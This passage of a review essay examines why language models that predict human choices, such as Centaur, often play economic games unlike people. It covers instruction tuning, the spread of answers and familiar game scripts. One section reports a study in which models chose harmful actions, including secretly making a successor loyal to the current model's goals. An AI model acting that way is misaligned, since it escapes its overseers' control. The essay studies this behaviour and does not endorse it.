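Other critics questioned what Centaur's predictions depend on. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, and *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, by Liu and Ding, each tested the model on four experiments with parts of the prompt removed. Centaur kept most of its accuracy when it was given only a person's past choices or when the instructions were removed. A model that doesn't use the instructions can't respond properly when the rules change. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues add that simple changes to an experiment could produce "wildly implausible behaviour".

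Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, offer a partial defence. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data and tested them with parts of the prompt missing in about 30 experiments. When they replaced what people saw and the results of their choices with generic text, the models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Past choices alone were therefore not enough to predict the next one. But Oh and Gobet tested their own models and measured only next-choice prediction, so their results don't answer Namazova and colleagues.

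The same study shows that success on familiar experiments can be a poor guide to performance on new ones. All 14 trained models predicted new participants in the familiar experiments better than the best untrained model, Qwen3-14B, but only three of them beat it on 18 new experiments. Most of the 14 were at a disadvantage because they were much smaller than Qwen3-14B, though size had mattered little in the familiar experiments. More training data of the same kind would probably not close the gap, since each doubling of the data brought a smaller improvement even on the familiar experiments.

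### The follow-up by Centaur's creators

Binz and his co-authors don't appear to have published a point-by-point reply to these critics. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no answer when it published its article. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a new study by a larger team, is the closest thing to a reply. It uses Psych-201, an expanded collection of about 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants.

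Centaur predicted responses better than the model it came from on tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, which supports the original claim that its training carries over to new tasks. Instruction tuning and reasoning training made predictions slightly worse, by averages of 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations respectively. Further training can therefore move a model towards human behaviour or away from it, depending on what the training rewards.

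The Psych-201 researchers also added personal details to the prompt, such as age, education, nationality and questionnaire scores. This made almost no difference to predictions of individual responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Na and colleagues' behavioural profiles may have helped because they describe how someone acted in a similar game, which age and education indicate only indirectly. The Psych-201 models were also already given a person's earlier choices in the same experiment, which may have left little for personal details to add, while Na and colleagues simulated new groups from the beginning.

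All the Psych-201 scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next response from that person's real history. They add to the evidence that Centaur can do this on new tasks, but they don't test whether it behaves like a person when the history consists of its own earlier choices.

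## Why knowing how people behave need not produce human-like behaviour

Centaur predicts a person's next choice well, but it doesn't always act like a person when it plays by itself. Similarly, ordinary models can explain free-riding and conditional cooperation, but when copies of them play a public goods game, contributions often rise instead of falling. There are at least five possible explanations, which concern how models use what they have read, what that text contains, how instruction tuning changes a model, how models respond to familiar games, and whether a program with nothing to lose can play like a person.

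### Describing a behaviour without showing it

Language models can predict a good deal about how people respond to experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), the largest test of this, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects, such as how much a message changes people's average answer to a question. GPT-4 received the messages, the questions and descriptions of hypothetical respondents, and estimated how each respondent would answer. The researchers compared its average answers across conditions to predict each effect.

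The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts by people. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training text, so GPT-4 was not simply reproducing results from that text. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but pooled expert forecasts of those effects were no better.

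The same model, GPT-4, chose 19 shekels every time in the 11–20 game. The two results are compatible because predicting a difference between conditions is easier than reproducing behaviour. Suppose people rate a policy at 50 out of 100 without a message and 54 with it, while simulated people rate it at 70 and 78. The simulation gets the direction of the effect right, but its ratings are at least 20 points too high and its effect is twice the true size. If it doubled every effect, its effects would still correlate perfectly with the real ones. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4 overestimated effects by a factor of about two.

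A model can also simulate behaviour well but describe it poorly. In *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024), the results of simulated auctions closely matched auction theory, but the model's direct predictions of the prices were inaccurate.

Training a model on a document about human behaviour teaches it to produce similar text, and may or may not also change how it acts. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses information from its training that the prompt doesn't mention. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early example by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

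Training a model on a description of a behaviour can teach it to produce that behaviour, but not reliably. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on instructions, such as the code of short arithmetic functions, then tested whether the models could carry them out. Learning to reproduce an instruction did not by itself teach a model to follow it. The models did much better when the training also included other instructions with worked examples, in a suitable order. One instruction could then replace up to 100 examples, though models still followed it less reliably than an instruction given in the prompt. They also learned algorithms better from code than from ordinary language, and most findings about human cooperation are written in ordinary language.

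Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can also make the behaviour easier to learn later. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a model was first trained on descriptions of a chatbot that uses many words beginning with vowels. It then needed four rounds of training on examples to reach a level that a model not trained on the descriptions reached in seven.

A model's behaviour may also depend on whose behaviour its training text describes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. They asked each version to choose, as an AI assistant, between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model can make its successor secretly loyal to the current model's goals. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices before instruction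 tuning.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary amount, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary amount, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The added documents made up only about 1 percent of the training text. Descriptions of good behaviour greatly changed the models' choices, even in scenarios the documents hadn't covered, which is strong evidence that descriptions can affect behaviour. Descriptions of bad behaviour had little effect. After instruction tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful action in 9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

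These documents described AI systems, and the models answered as AI systems. Reports of public goods experiments describe students, so a model could learn what students do without acting that way as an assistant. In the 2023 experiment by Phelps and Russell, GPT-3.5 played much as people do when the prompt described it as a participant in a psychology experiment, but not when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. However, telling models they were human players didn't make their answers in the 11–20 game more like people's.

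Models can also learn a fact in only one direction, a problem called the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of models that learn that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but often can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) suggest that the problem comes from learning to predict text from left to right, not from failing to understand that "mother of" and "child of" are inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removed it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines why models that fill in hidden words, instead of writing from left to right, are less prone to it.

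Gao and colleagues' recital test could miss what a model remembers of the 11–20 game, partly because of the reversal curse. The test gave the model the game's name and asked for the instructions, whereas a player is given the instructions and has to make a choice.

If models play unlike people because they don't use what they know, putting that knowledge in the prompt should help, and it often does. Supplying Arad and Rubinstein's paper brought GPT-4's answers much closer to people's, and reminding models of their own beliefs about trust made two out of three play more consistently with those beliefs. This explanation would be less plausible if a model forecast human choices accurately in a game but still played unlike people after reading its own forecast. If its forecasts were as poor as its play, the model might lack the knowledge.

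### Averages and individuals

If half the people in a group each give all 20 of their tokens and the other half give nothing, the average is 10. A model that always gives 10 would match that average but not the behaviour of anyone in the group. Articles about experiments usually discuss averages more than individual choices, so a model trained on them could learn the average but little about the spread.

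Manning and Horton found this kind of mismatch when they gave a language model six dictator games from Charness and Rabin. Each game offers two ways of dividing money, labelled "Left" and "Right". People were divided between the options in five games. In the sixth, where "Left" was worse for someone and better for nobody, everyone chose "Right". Without special instructions, the model strongly favoured "Right" in nearly every game. Some of this preference could come from the option's label or position rather than the amounts.

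*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of variety in 20 models, using choices from economics games on the online platform MobLab and answers to a personality questionnaire. The table gives averages over nine tasks. The first figure is the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 means equal variety. The second is the error in the model's average, in human standard deviations.

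| Model | Variety compared with people | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Claude Opus 5 had the most accurate averages in this comparison, but its choices varied the least, as one would expect from a model that had learned mostly about averages. Centaur, which learned from individual choices, varied nearly as much as people do.

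But a model's answers can have a narrow spread even if it has learned how much people vary. In most of the nine tasks, the model has to make a prediction about a particular person, and the best guess is usually the typical answer. Suppose 70 percent of people give nothing and 30 percent give 20 tokens. Guessing zero for everyone has no spread and produces an average error of 6 tokens. Guessing zero or 20 at random in the correct proportions reproduces the human spread but raises the average error to 8.4 tokens, because 42 percent of the guesses are wrong by 20.

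The rankings show the same conflict. Centaur came second out of 20 at matching distributions but eighteenth at predicting individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 came ninth at matching distributions and third at predicting individuals.

One task avoids the conflict because it requires only the spread of first moves in a population. Another sample of people would be about 2.0 from the human distribution, but Centaur was 16.9 away, Claude Opus 5 was 26.7 and GPT-5.4 was 31.4. These distances combine errors in the average with errors in the spread. Centaur's distance shows that a model can have a nearly human amount of variety in general without matching people's choices in games.

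Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on 649,394 examples from games, questionnaires and research abstracts. Their match with human distributions improved by 46 to 63 percent, but their predictions about individuals improved by only 4 to 12 percent. Individual records therefore seem to supply something the models lacked. However, both are chat models, so the extra training may have restored variety that instruction tuning had removed.

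Text also contains much more than averages. The public data from the Barcelona games list every decision, and novels and online arguments are full of people who behave differently from one another. If averages in the text are the main reason models show too little variety, a base model, which has learned only to predict text, should already vary less than people do.

### One assistant in place of many people

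A base model can continue a text in the voice of a miser or a saint. Instruction tuning makes some of those continuations more likely than others, depending on what human raters or other sources of reward favour. Shapira and colleagues cite a standard result about the outcome of this training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β controls how close the tuned model stays to the base model. Suppose a base model cooperates 40 percent of the time, roughly as people do, and cooperative answers earn 1 more unit of reward than selfish ones. Tuning raises the cooperation rate to 83 percent with β = 0.5 and to 97 percent with β = 0.25. A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore almost eliminate the behaviour they like less.

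Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions. At each decision, a model read the rules and the history so far but didn't play the game itself. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and calculated how well these probabilities correlated with people's choices. The table counts the pairs in which the base model did better and those in which the tuned model did.

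| Game | Round 1: base | Round 1: tuned | Later rounds: base | Later rounds: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 32 | 61 | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 33 | 39 | 56 | 1 |
| Deciding whether to believe a seller | 23 | 30 | 31 | 8 |

Tuned models have the advantage only until the players have a shared history. Shapira and colleagues suggest that first-round choices fit theory or good manners more closely. Later, people retaliate, bluff and respond to a partner's reputation, which raters may not approve of in an assistant.

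Base models still won by about five to one when both models in a pair received identical prompts, so the prompt format doesn't explain their advantage. The advantage also persisted when prompts asked for different behaviour. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a human would do, and 100 of 106 when it described a selfish person.

The evidence is weaker for social dilemmas. Base models did better in 81 of 94 comparisons in a set that combined the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a coordination game, but the median difference in correlation was only 0.04 for the smallest models and 0.11 for the largest, compared with 0.36 for the largest models in bargaining. All the human decisions also came from games against language models or strategies based on them.

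A correlation with people's choices doesn't measure variety, either. *BehaviorBench* measures it but doesn't compare base and tuned versions of the same model. The closest evidence that tuning reduces variety comes from Han and colleagues, who found that tuning made most self-reported traits steadier, but they used questionnaires rather than games.

Tuning also probably does not always produce an agreeable player. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely did in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, though both models are tuned. Tuning may favour a single character in each model, which can be generous in one model and selfish in another. This explanation would be wrong if base models varied as little as their tuned versions in the same games.

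### Familiar games as scripts

A model may match a game to a famous experiment and give the usual answer even though the payoffs have changed. Qwen3 32B did something like this when it sometimes defected in the last round of a game where cooperating always gave a higher payoff.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate a game's payoffs from its familiar words. Its ordinary prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1. One variant replaces these with the payoffs of a stag hunt, where cooperating is the better reply to a partner who cooperates. Another keeps the original payoffs but calls the options "stag" and "hare". A player who follows the payoffs should respond to the new numbers and ignore the new names.

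They also changed rock–paper–scissors so that a win of paper over rock counts three times as much. The usual advice to play each move a third of the time no longer works, because an opponent who always plays paper then wins two thirds of a point per round on average. In the new equilibrium, players choose scissors three fifths of the time and each of the other moves one fifth. Georgousis and colleagues conclude that the models they tested were limited in how well they responded to changed incentives and structures.

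However, a model that had memorised human results should at least behave like people in the ordinary version of a famous game, and most models don't. In the ordinary 16-round prisoner's dilemma, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated with each other in every round, including the last. People rarely do this, and backward induction implies defecting in every round. In SILICA's ordinary public goods game, no model matched both the human starting level and the decline, although these are among the best-known findings about the game.

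If models follow scripts, the scripts may often come from sources other than human data, perhaps a textbook solution or the common moral that cooperation is best for everyone. This explanation accounts better for models that miss a change in the rules than for models that play unlike people in the first place.

Comparing famous games with new ones that have the same incentives can test whether memory of a famous game causes a model to ignore changes to its payoffs. If the model ignores changes equally often in both kinds of game, memory is not the cause. R1-Distill adjusted correctly when refusing an ultimatum offer paid 40 points, which also shows that recognising a game needn't prevent a model from following its payoffs.

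### Nothing to lose

People play these games after a lifetime in which trusting too much has hurt them. A language model has no such experience and no material needs. Gao and colleagues relate models' failures to this difference. Models learn statistical patterns in text, while survival and reproduction shaped human aims. Bickley makes a similar point about simulated survey respondents, who have no lived experience and no real stake in the issue.

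One reply uses Phelps and Russell's distinction between a model and the character it plays. A character can want points for the length of a conversation, and the record of earlier rounds gives it a history of being exploited. GPT-4, for example, refused to cooperate for nine rounds after a single defection. Tice and colleagues also treat a base model's behaviour as depending on the persona it adopts, and they changed that behaviour greatly with text alone. Training on text about well-behaved AI did not give their models any more at stake.

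The argument about money is also weaker than it looks, because Thielmann and colleagues pooled studies and found that the links between personality and behaviour differed little when real money was at stake. But the people in those studies had experienced real losses before taking part, so the finding doesn't rebut the argument about history.

A lack of stakes can't explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more than GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's games, though neither had anything to lose. Centaur also had nothing at stake, yet it became better at predicting people than the model it came from.

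This explanation is the hardest to test because promising a model real money changes the words in its prompt as well as the stakes, so a change in its play could be a response to the words. A better experiment would train copies of a model through repeated games in which exploitation lowers their training reward. If those copies then played new games more like people than copies trained only on written records of the same rounds did, consequences would seem to matter. If a model without any such training reproduced human choices across many new games, including the differences between people, stakes would be unnecessary for human-like behaviour.

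### Telling the explanations apart

Some of these explanations can be true together. Text about experiments could give a model too little information about how people vary, and instruction tuning could then remove some of the remaining variety. These two explanations conflict only over how much variety was lost at each stage. A lack of stakes is compatible with all the other explanations.

Failing to use knowledge and following a script are harder to combine as explanations. A model that fails to use its knowledge has read how people play but doesn't act on it, while a model that follows a script acts on something it has read even where that no longer applies. The same model could do the first in an obscure game and the second in a famous one, but they can't both explain the same choice if they involve the same piece of knowledge.

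One experiment could test most of the explanations at once. Researchers would ask a base model and its tuned version to forecast how people's contributions are distributed in a public goods game. Each model would then play the game, once with its forecast in the prompt and once without. The researchers would repeat everything with a return of 1.2 points per contributed point instead of 0.4, so that players earn more by contributing their points than by keeping them. People would also have to play both versions.

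| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Forecasts are accurate but play is not, until the forecast is in the prompt | The model describes behaviour without using the description |
| Both versions of the model get the average right but vary too little | The text taught averages |
| The base model varies as people do and the tuned one doesn't | Instruction tuning removed the variety |
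| Play hardly changes when the return rises to 1.2, though people's does | The model follows a script |
| Forecasts are accurate, but neither the base model nor the forecast in the prompt brings play closer to people's | Missing stakes or experience remain possible |

Base models don't reliably answer questions, so such a test needs a suitable answer format. When Shapira and colleagues replaced their structured format with looser wording, the probability that base models gave to valid answers fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. With a suitable format, researchers could record the probability that a model gives to each contribution from 0 to 20.

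A model could match the spread of first-round contributions perfectly by choosing at random in human proportions. To check for lasting differences between players, the researchers could start each simulated player with the first few contributions of a real participant and let the model continue. Some people in Zurich never gave anything. If a simulated player who starts that way soon gives as much as everyone else, the model has reproduced the group's first round without reproducing how a free-rider behaves over time.
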